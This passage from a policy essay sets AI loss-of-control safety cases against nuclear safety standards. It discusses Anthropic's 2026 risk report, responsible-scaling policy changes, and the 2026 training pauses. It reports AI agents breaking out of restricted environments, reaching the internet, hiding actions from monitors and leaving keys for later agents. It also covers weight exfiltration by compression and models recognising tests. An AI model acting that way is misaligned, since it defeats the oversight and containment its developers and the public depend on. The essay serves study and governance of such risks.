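| Outside audit | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claims | By the errors it has found; nobody knows how many it misses |

### The parts of a safety case

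A safety case combines such evidence into one argument that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when regulators began to doubt that following design rules made companies think comprehensively about safety. Development assurance concerns how engineers built a system, whereas a safety case must address whether the resulting system is safe enough. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

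*Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In its example, the objective is that an AI system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The example's scope allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If the system improves by more than that, the developer needs a new safety case.

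The invented example below covers one path to loss of control and uses the data limit discussed earlier. The last column lists "defeaters", findings that would undermine the case.

| Part | Example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model does coding work inside the company for six months, with its current tools | Someone gives the agents a new tool |
| Objective | The chance that a copy of the model leaves the company is below one in a million | None, but other paths need their own cases |
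| Argument | The weights take up one terabyte and the network lets out one gigabyte a day, so copying them would take 1,000 days | The agents compress the weights or find another way out |
| Evidence | The network's design, transfer tests and records of outgoing data | The tests missed a connection |

Compression is a serious problem for this case. If the agents could shrink the weights to a sixth of their size and the model still worked, sending them would take about 167 days, which is less than six months. The developer could lower the limit to 100 megabytes a day, so that even the compressed weights would take more than four and a half years to send.

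The other way out, one the developer has missed, is harder to deal with. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that such a route exists, and a 1% chance that an agent would find and use it during the six months if it does. That leaves a risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the objective, even if the argument about the network is perfect.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report and the nuclear guide

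Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the closest public documents to a loss-of-control safety case. Anthropic said it chose the name "risk report" for an earlier pilot because it was not claiming to have achieved a level of risk set in advance. The IAEA's guide on practical elimination, SSG-88, calls for a demonstration against a standard, so Anthropic did not set out to pass the test applied here. Comparing the report with SSG-88 still shows how much further a developer would have to go.

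The section on misalignment makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which are roughly the abilities needed to do harm without being caught.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
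5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment and from the kind that appears only in some contexts.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats sufficiently.
8. The risk from someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* combines the claims into a total risk, which is the sum of the risks from known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown misalignment that depends on context. Each of these risks is the product of three terms, roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, the chance that it leads to an attempt at catastrophic harm, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. This is the same kind of calculation as a fault tree, except that most of the values are described in words.

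Verbal ratings can cover a wide range of probabilities. For unknown pervasive misalignment, suppose that "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and that safeguards "somewhat likely" to work fail one time in three. Anthropic gave neither figure. Multiplied together, they give about 1 in 300. To bring the risk down to one in a million, the remaining factor would have to be no more than about 1 in 3,300, and according to the post, the report gives no rating for it. A developer could fairly call a risk of 1 in 300 "low" in ordinary conversation, but it is more than 3,000 times the limit.

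Another problem with Claim 3 is that the arguments for it may not be independent. Anthropic draws its four arguments from experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and the results of alignment tests. It rates unknown pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these arguments, "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, and "very unlikely" on all four combined. Moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are reasonably independent, but the company's confidence in its earlier models probably rests largely on alignment tests too. If models can recognise such tests, the first and last arguments fail together, as two safety barriers would if they shared a cause of failure.

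| What SSG-88 asks for | What Anthropic's report contains | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| A defined, unacceptable outcome | Catastrophic harm from misalignment, with reversible and irreversible threats treated separately | Fairly close, though it rates the overall risk in words |
| A search for all paths, grouped into bounding cases | Specific pathways with separate assessments, and a claim that the threat modelling is sufficient | Partly, since nobody can yet show that the list is complete |
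| Adequate barriers for each path | Monitoring, protection of the weights, isolated environments, review of code changes, and filters that block actions | Fairly close in kind, but "likely to be mitigated" is far weaker than "extremely unlikely" |
| Independence between barriers | No separate section on shared causes of failure | Far |
| Models validated for the purpose | Evaluations of the monitoring, and alignment tests | Partly, since models may recognise tests |
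| Conservative treatment of uncertainty | Four stated limitations | Open about uncertainty, but without a demonstrated margin |

Irreversible threats are the closest match to the accidents a nuclear designer must practically eliminate, because no later response can undo them. Much of Anthropic's monitoring takes place after the action, which can help staff deal with a reversible threat, but the safety case for an irreversible one has to depend on barriers that block the action in time. Anthropic rates catastrophe from irreversible threats as "likely" to be mitigated when the misalignment is known or depends on context, a weaker standard than a nuclear regulator would accept for a burst reactor vessel.

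Anthropic is candid about the four limitations. The models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often, and some misalignment might be both harder to find and more harmful than expected. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also thinks models may understand how it oversees them better than its researchers realise. In a nuclear safety case, the designer would have to show that the conclusion holds under each of these possibilities, or add protection until it does.

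The report also includes Claude's assessment of the argument. That may catch mistakes, but it adds little independence because Claude belongs to the model family under review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review but had not done so, and he thought it should next time. He also noted that Anthropic's report covers events only up to 15 July, about a month before publication.

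Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This shows that the company revised its assessment in response to bad news, and a safety case that nothing could change would be worthless. But the ratings have no numbers attached, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

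### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Most discussion of safety cases concerns the decision to release a model, which comes too late to prevent a loss of control during training or internal use.

Moving the decision earlier makes the case harder to write. The developer can test the current model, but it has to argue that the model will remain safe through further training until the next review. If dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, as Anthropic's report says they might, good test results today are weak evidence that the model will be safe next month. The developer would have to review the model often, or rely on barriers strong enough for a model much more capable than the one it has tested.

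Nuclear regulators also work in stages and can require separate approval before an operator loads fuel or raises the power. Physicists can predict what a reactor will do at the next stage. Without comparable predictions, an AI regulator would have more reason to stop at each stage and less evidence for letting the developer proceed.

### Confirmation bias and unsupported confidence

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who developed systems-theoretic process analysis, objected to safety cases in 2011. She warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away evidence against it. Engineers find more hazards if they try to show that the system is unsafe.

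In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe and treated the work largely as paperwork.

AI developers have stronger reasons to be biased than engineers documenting an old aircraft. A developer writes the safety case for its own frontier model, which may be worth billions of dollars, while competitors are about to release theirs. The evidence is also ambiguous enough to support several conclusions. If a new model misbehaves less in tests, its developer can credit better training and mention only in the limitations section that the model may have recognized it was being tested.

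*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a MIRI essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a related criticism of the policies behind these arguments. It examines five developers' frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and concludes that the developers plan for dangers they can identify and largely ignore the rest. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had left out no substantial threat, but excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because the ability was not well enough understood. Developers should include poorly understood threats and assign them more uncertainty.

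Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate, detect, or contain a dangerous ability, and then state the remaining risk. They expect people to dispute the figures and see this as a benefit, because nobody can correct an estimate that a developer keeps to itself.

Some of this criticism is now out of date. In its August report, Anthropic states its assumptions, defends its list of threats and says where the report might be wrong. The central complaint still applies, because a verbal rating does not show how much risk the company has accepted. Collman and colleagues believe an honest calculation would probably show that the risk is unacceptable. Some developers would certainly disagree, but publishing the calculation would let others judge.

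Independent review is one of the two main replies that supporters of safety cases give to the charge of bias. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends that someone other than the author examine the case before it reaches decision-makers. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold is a small piece of evidence that reviewers with enough access can resist a developer's view.

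Independent review can still fail. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser that did not challenge it properly. An adviser who depends on the company for money or access may hesitate to reject its work. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

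The other reply is to make the search for defeaters part of the case. A developer could give a separate team the job of breaking each claim, reward it for succeeding, and publish what it tried. This follows Leveson's advice by giving somebody a reason to show that the system is unsafe. In the data limit example, such a team would probably have thought of compression within an hour.

The team also needs a way to block the decision. If it finds that two arguments depend on the same unreliable test, and the developer only lists this as a limitation, the document becomes more accurate but the model is no safer. The developer should have to say in advance which findings would defeat the case, so that it cannot later dismiss them as minor.

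## Deciding what follows when the demonstration fails

If a nuclear designer's demonstration does not satisfy the regulator, the regulator can refuse a licence, and the reactor cannot operate. No regulator asks for such a demonstration from AI developers, who already run agents for which they could not provide one. People who accept this disagree about what should happen next. Some want developers to stop, while others want them to reduce the risk as far as they reasonably can, or to continue under temporary permission. A few think the nuclear and aviation standards are the wrong ones for AI.

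### Not building until someone meets the standard

MIRI and the signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, including Stuart Russell, would keep the standard and wait until developers can meet it. The statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, and they want an international halt.

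Their best argument is that developers should bear the burden of proof. Miotti, in *Taking control*, a paper written for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, argued that company safety policies get this backwards by letting a developer carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. In other high-risk industries, the operator has to show that an activity is safe before it starts. If an accident is irreversible, evidence of danger may arrive too late to help.

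Miotti proposed two thresholds of computing power. Developers could train models below the lower threshold freely. Between the two, they would have to convince a regulator that they were keeping the risk of extinction acceptably low. Above the upper threshold, only a single international research body could build models. He gave examples of the evidence a regulator might want, such as proof that bypassing a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But he conceded that, in practice, AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

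So no developer could have met his requirement in 2023, and people who favour a halt seem to think this is still true. The 2025 statement's signatories presumably believe the scientific consensus is missing, and Collman and colleagues at MIRI thought an honest calculation would probably show an unacceptable risk.

The main objection is that a halt works only if every country able to build frontier AI takes part. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1940s proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and the treaty that later limited the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other.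 The United States and China may need a similar sense of shared danger before they agree to stop. But opinion can shift quickly, as it did in the late 1940s, when governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

A halt would also be more disruptive now than when Miotti suggested an upper threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. Many models in everyday use took more computing power than that to train, so the cap would stop companies from replacing ordinary products as well as from building superintelligence. Miotti also expected the threshold to need regular revision, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

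A halt could last indefinitely if no one has agreed on the conditions for ending it. A reactor designer knows roughly what a successful demonstration looks like before starting one, while an AI developer would be waiting for scientific consensus on methods that may not exist. That is a good reason to fund research into such methods during a halt, but it does not show that building without them is safe.

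### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

When engineers cannot eliminate a risk, their principle is to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, an operator must do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. Under British law, an operator may skip a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

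The principle is especially useful because a regulator can apply it without knowing the total risk. For example, checking every route to the internet before Anthropic's security tests would have taken very little effort. An inspector could fault a developer for skipping such a check without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

But the principle was meant to work together with the upper limit. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of losing control, takes every practicable precaution and reduces that chance to 5%. In the British scheme, it would still have to stop.

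The comparison of cost and benefit also behaves strangely when the harm is extinction. American agencies value a life saved at very roughly $10 million. On that basis, a measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth

8 billion people × $10 million × 10⁻⁶ = $80 billion

Almost any safety measure would then count as practicable, including a long delay. But nobody can show that a particular measure reduces the risk by one in a million, so a company could just as easily call the benefit unproven and spend nothing. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high.

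### Comparing the risk with what competitors would do

Some developers judge their models by marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk that would exist without it. Anthropic moved towards this approach with a new version of its policy, announced on 24 February 2026. The earlier version set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that it also committed the company to pausing development if necessary. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the earlier version's benefits and shortcomings.

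The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

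Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **It has a clear lead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost the lead.
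- **Its competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if several developers are closely matched and one of them is careless, which is when a firm commitment would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. It must then also publish a comparison with competitors, an account of the benefits of continuing, and a record of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

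The marginal argument works best for misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, withholding yours changes little. Loss of control is different because each developer's agents can escape on their own. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1% risk per year. The chance that at least one of them loses control is then

- with four developers: 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%
- with five developers: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

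The fifth developer adds almost its full 1% to the total risk, however reckless the others are. Its presence can reduce the total only if it makes the others safer, or if its customers and staff would otherwise move to other companies and make them more dangerous. To offset the risk it adds in this example, it would have to cut the others' combined risk by about a quarter, as much as shutting one of them down would. A leading safety laboratory might conceivably have that effect, but Anthropic's policy does not require the company to estimate it before going ahead.

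Ziosi and colleagues worry instead that companies choose inconsistent baselines. Some compare a model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. Absolute risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, risk can reach about 6.7 times its starting level after twenty new models. European transport regulators also use a comparative rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But their baseline is a transport system whose record they know, while an AI developer may be comparing its model with one that nobody has shown to be safe.

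The change also damaged trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as going back on earlier commitments. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment people should hold the company to. Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He may be right about what a single company can sensibly promise, but a limit gives the public little protection if the company can drop it when it becomes a competitive disadvantage. Miotti had already complained in 2023 that these policies let companies drop limits in this way.

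Anthropic, itself an AI developer, recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Permission in stages

A regulator with that authority could allow a limited activity for a limited time and state in advance what would end the permission, rather than choosing between a halt and open-ended permission. Existing proposals include many of the parts this would need, such as Miotti's thresholds and the safety cases that OpenAI wants before training continues.

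| Term | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Capability | The permission covers models up to a stated level of skill at hacking and unsupervised work |
| Duration | It lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model |
| Precursor limit | Any unauthorised access to an outside system suspends it |
| Stopping | The developer halts all the agents within an hour |
| Restarting | An outside team has confirmed the cause and tested the repair |

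This approach is attractive because people can check every line. Anyone with access to the records can count break-ins, even though nobody can tell whether a developer's risk is below one in a million a year. Developers would also gain experience at each stage that they could use to argue for moving to the next.

However, passing a stage is much weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger. If agents broke into outside systems once a month on average, there would be about a 99.8% chance that the permission ended early. If six months passed without a break-in, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that break-ins happened less than about once every two months on average. A precursor limit therefore removes obviously unsafe developers, but the regulator learns little about the rest.

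Capability is also an imperfect way to define the stages. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it is a proxy for risk that omits much of what determines risk, such as where people use the system and who might attack it. Developers also apply their existing capability thresholds differently. Some say they would stop development at a threshold, while others add safeguards and continue. Developers often leave no safety margin in case their tests have missed something.

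### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which suggests how stopping rules might operate. OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. About three weeks later, it had to stop again.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these let agents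 move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

According to The Tribune, OpenAI's evidence for restarting was that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out a difficult way, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. In June, a monitor raised an alert, but staff let the test continue. The improved shutdown system may prevent this from happening again, but a nuclear regulator would want evidence that it does.

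On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, training had been running again for three weeks.

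The discovery of break-ins during its own tests led Anthropic to halt outside cybersecurity tests and pause its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company restarted after improving its monitoring and test environments, and appears to have decided for itself when those improvements were sufficient.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Two leading companies stopped valuable work while their rivals continued, and neither lost its place at the frontier. But a pause of days or weeks sets a company back much less than one that lasts until the developer can show that loss of control is extremely unlikely.

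The pauses also show a weakness of voluntary stopping. Neither company seems to have published its conditions for restarting before it needed them, so each could judge its repairs by whatever evidence it had by then. A precursor limit like the hypothetical one above would have applied to many incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

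### Rejecting the transfer

Some critics think importing these standards is a mistake. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a risk: looking at how often similar events have happened, calculating from a well-tested theory, and asking people for their judgement. There are no past cases of human extinction by AI and no well-tested theory of it, which leaves only judgement. Forecasters can show that they are good at predicting elections, but this is little evidence that they can predict events that have never occurred.

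*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposes resilience as an alternative, meaning that society should become better at absorbing and repairing harm from any source. The paper predicts that AI will spread slowly through the economy, and that an organisation will usually want to see a system perform well in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. It also argues against restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because this would create single points of failure.

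Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the risk estimates is hard to answer, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. A nuclear regulator would treat uncertainty about the risk as a reason to withhold permission. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a government should not impose large burdens on the public because of a danger nobody can measure, so the disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty.

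The events of 2026 count partly against them. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to gain access to outside systems that no one had trusted them with. But people discovered the break-ins, repaired the damage and warned the affected organisations, as a resilient society should.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, has a different objection. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that engineers cannot assess a system's hazards until they know what it is for and where it will operate. An aircraft manufacturer can ask what happens if the flaps fail during landing, but a general-purpose agent has no equivalent of landing for an analyst to examine. Khlaaf objects to borrowing the language of safety engineering without the definitions it depends on, but she doesn't want weaker rules. In an article for Time the same year, she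 argued that governments could regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear energy.

This seems right about general-purpose models, but developers could partly address it by defining a use. A company can describe the tools, permissions and surroundings of an agent that writes its internal code, and the systems-thinking researchers found hazards in such a case. It could not do the same for a model that millions of people use as they like. Khlaaf's argument therefore supports granting permission for particular uses and requiring a separate analysis for each new one.

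Hatz defends the comparison with nuclear technology against the charge that AI is too different. She found that researchers often use it to learn what will not work for AI, and that a large difference can be as informative as a similarity. Most of the works she reviewed concern weapons and international politics, but the point also holds for reactor safety. The comparison justifies asking a developer the questions a reactor designer has to answer, but not copying the numbers used for reactors.

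### Where the disagreements lie

| Position | How likely is loss of control? | Could people recover? | What would delay cost? | Would one developer's restraint help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt until the standard is met | Far too likely; MIRI expects disaster if anyone builds superintelligence | Probably not | Much less than a catastrophe | Not enough without an international agreement |
| Do what is practicable, or compare with competitors | Uncertain, but worth preparing for | Perhaps not | Influence and safety research, if a careful developer falls behind | It could make matters worse |
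| Give permission in stages | Uncertain, and rising with capability | Yes, in the early stages | Little, if each stop is short | Somewhat, but the rules should bind everyone |
| Reject the transfer | Nobody can put a useful number on it | Usually, if society prepares | Lost benefits and more concentrated power | Little |

The decision probably depends most on whether people could recover from a loss of control. Airlines became safe partly by learning from crashes, and staged permission relies on the same kind of learning. If the first loss of control might be permanent, developers can learn only from less serious incidents, and the argument for waiting becomes much stronger. People recovered from every known incident of 2026, but the developers still controlled the computers on which the models ran. Those recoveries are therefore weak evidence that people could regain control of an agent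 running on other computers.

The cost of delay is easier to discuss with an example. Suppose that a year's delay would cost a million lives that AI-assisted medicine could have saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

1 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8,000

That is easy to believe for someone who thinks the danger is around 10%, and impossible for someone who thinks it is one in a million. But waiting a year doesn't reduce the danger if nobody improves the barriers or the tests in that time.

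The value of one developer's restraint depends on how its competitors would respond. They might take its customers and continue at the same speed, or they might slow down because the pressure has eased. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous and investment in safety can increase total risk by encouraging everyone to release immature systems sooner. Under that model, a careful company doesn't necessarily make the race safer by staying in it.

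### What the law requires

Several laws mention loss of control but require much less than a demonstration. California's SB 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that Stix and colleagues say developers should identify, respond to and report. The statute counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground.

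The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Code of Practice, which offers one way to comply, lists loss of control among them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a process rather like a nuclear one. A developer sets criteria for acceptable risk and adds a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests miss some of its abilities, or somebody gets round the safeguards. It must then explain why it is going ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, it should add protection, hold the model back or withdraw it.

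The process has no equivalent of "extremely unlikely with a high level of confidence". A developer sets its own criteria and may describe its risk as "moderate" without giving a probability. A regulator can object to a poor assessment, but would have trouble showing that a developer had accepted too much risk, because the law does not set a limit.

In the United States, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes a system operating beyond the scope its designers intended, which most software does occasionally. A law requiring developers to practically eliminate loss of control in this sense would forbid nearly everything, so a legislature that wanted the nuclear standard would first need a narrower definition.

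No law in force appears to require developers to show that loss of control is impossible or extremely unlikely. Existing laws mainly require them to look for the risk, act on it and tell the authorities. These duties are useful, but a developer could fulfil them all and still run a risk that no nuclear regulator would allow.

### Planning for recovery

Nuclear regulators require emergency plans even for a radioactive release that the designer claims to have practically eliminated. AI developers have made no such claim, so governments have more reason to plan for a loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that most research is about preventing loss of control and very little is about responding to it.

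The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control slightly differently from the wording used so far, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". An extremely costly recovery therefore counts as a loss of control, which the phrase "no clear path" left unclear. Planners need a response plan for cases where recovery would be extremely costly. No such plan can work where recovery would be impossible, so the only remedy is to change conditions beforehand so that recovery becomes possible.

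Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for anyone to intervene, and adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately resists. An accident usually stops when somebody breaks the connection that drives it, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. But an adversary adapts, so people need a planned series of increasingly strong measures.

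| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic shutdown and isolation | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, and other AI systems used against it |
| Middle | Emergency limits on national networks and computing | Shutting down networks and denying access to computing, with international help |
| Highest | Shutdowns across several countries | Cutting power and industrial production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

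After stopping the system, people also need to remove the threat before they switch the networks back on. Otherwise, dormant copies that a hostile system may have left on other devices could start running again. The keys that OpenAI's agents left for later agents to find were a small example of the same problem.

The highest row of the table shows why preparation has to begin early. Cutting the power could kill people who depend on medical equipment and disrupt the supply of food and medicines. Knowing this, officials may hesitate until it is too late. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen food, drug and power supplies now, so that a shutdown would do less harm and somebody would be willing to order it. He would also rely on physical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, such as a shutdown control for power stations that has to be operated by hand. These limits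 are meant to make it possible to regain control where it would otherwise be impossible, even if doing so would still cause serious harm.

He considers this more politically achievable than slowing AI development, and he is probably right, because stronger food and power supplies are worth having anyway. The weak point of his framework is that it leaves out detection. He argues that a response should work even if detection is poor, but nobody will order a blackout in response to a danger they haven't noticed. OpenAI, for example, discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had announced the break-in.

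Drills would show how large this gap is. Miotti suggested that every few months a government should simulate an emergency, contact the developer and time how long it took to stop a training run or withdraw a product. ChatGPT might go offline for a few minutes during the drill. Drills would cost very little, and the government would no longer have to guess the response time. They would not help with a published model, because thousands of people might be running copies and the government would have nobody to contact who could stop them all.
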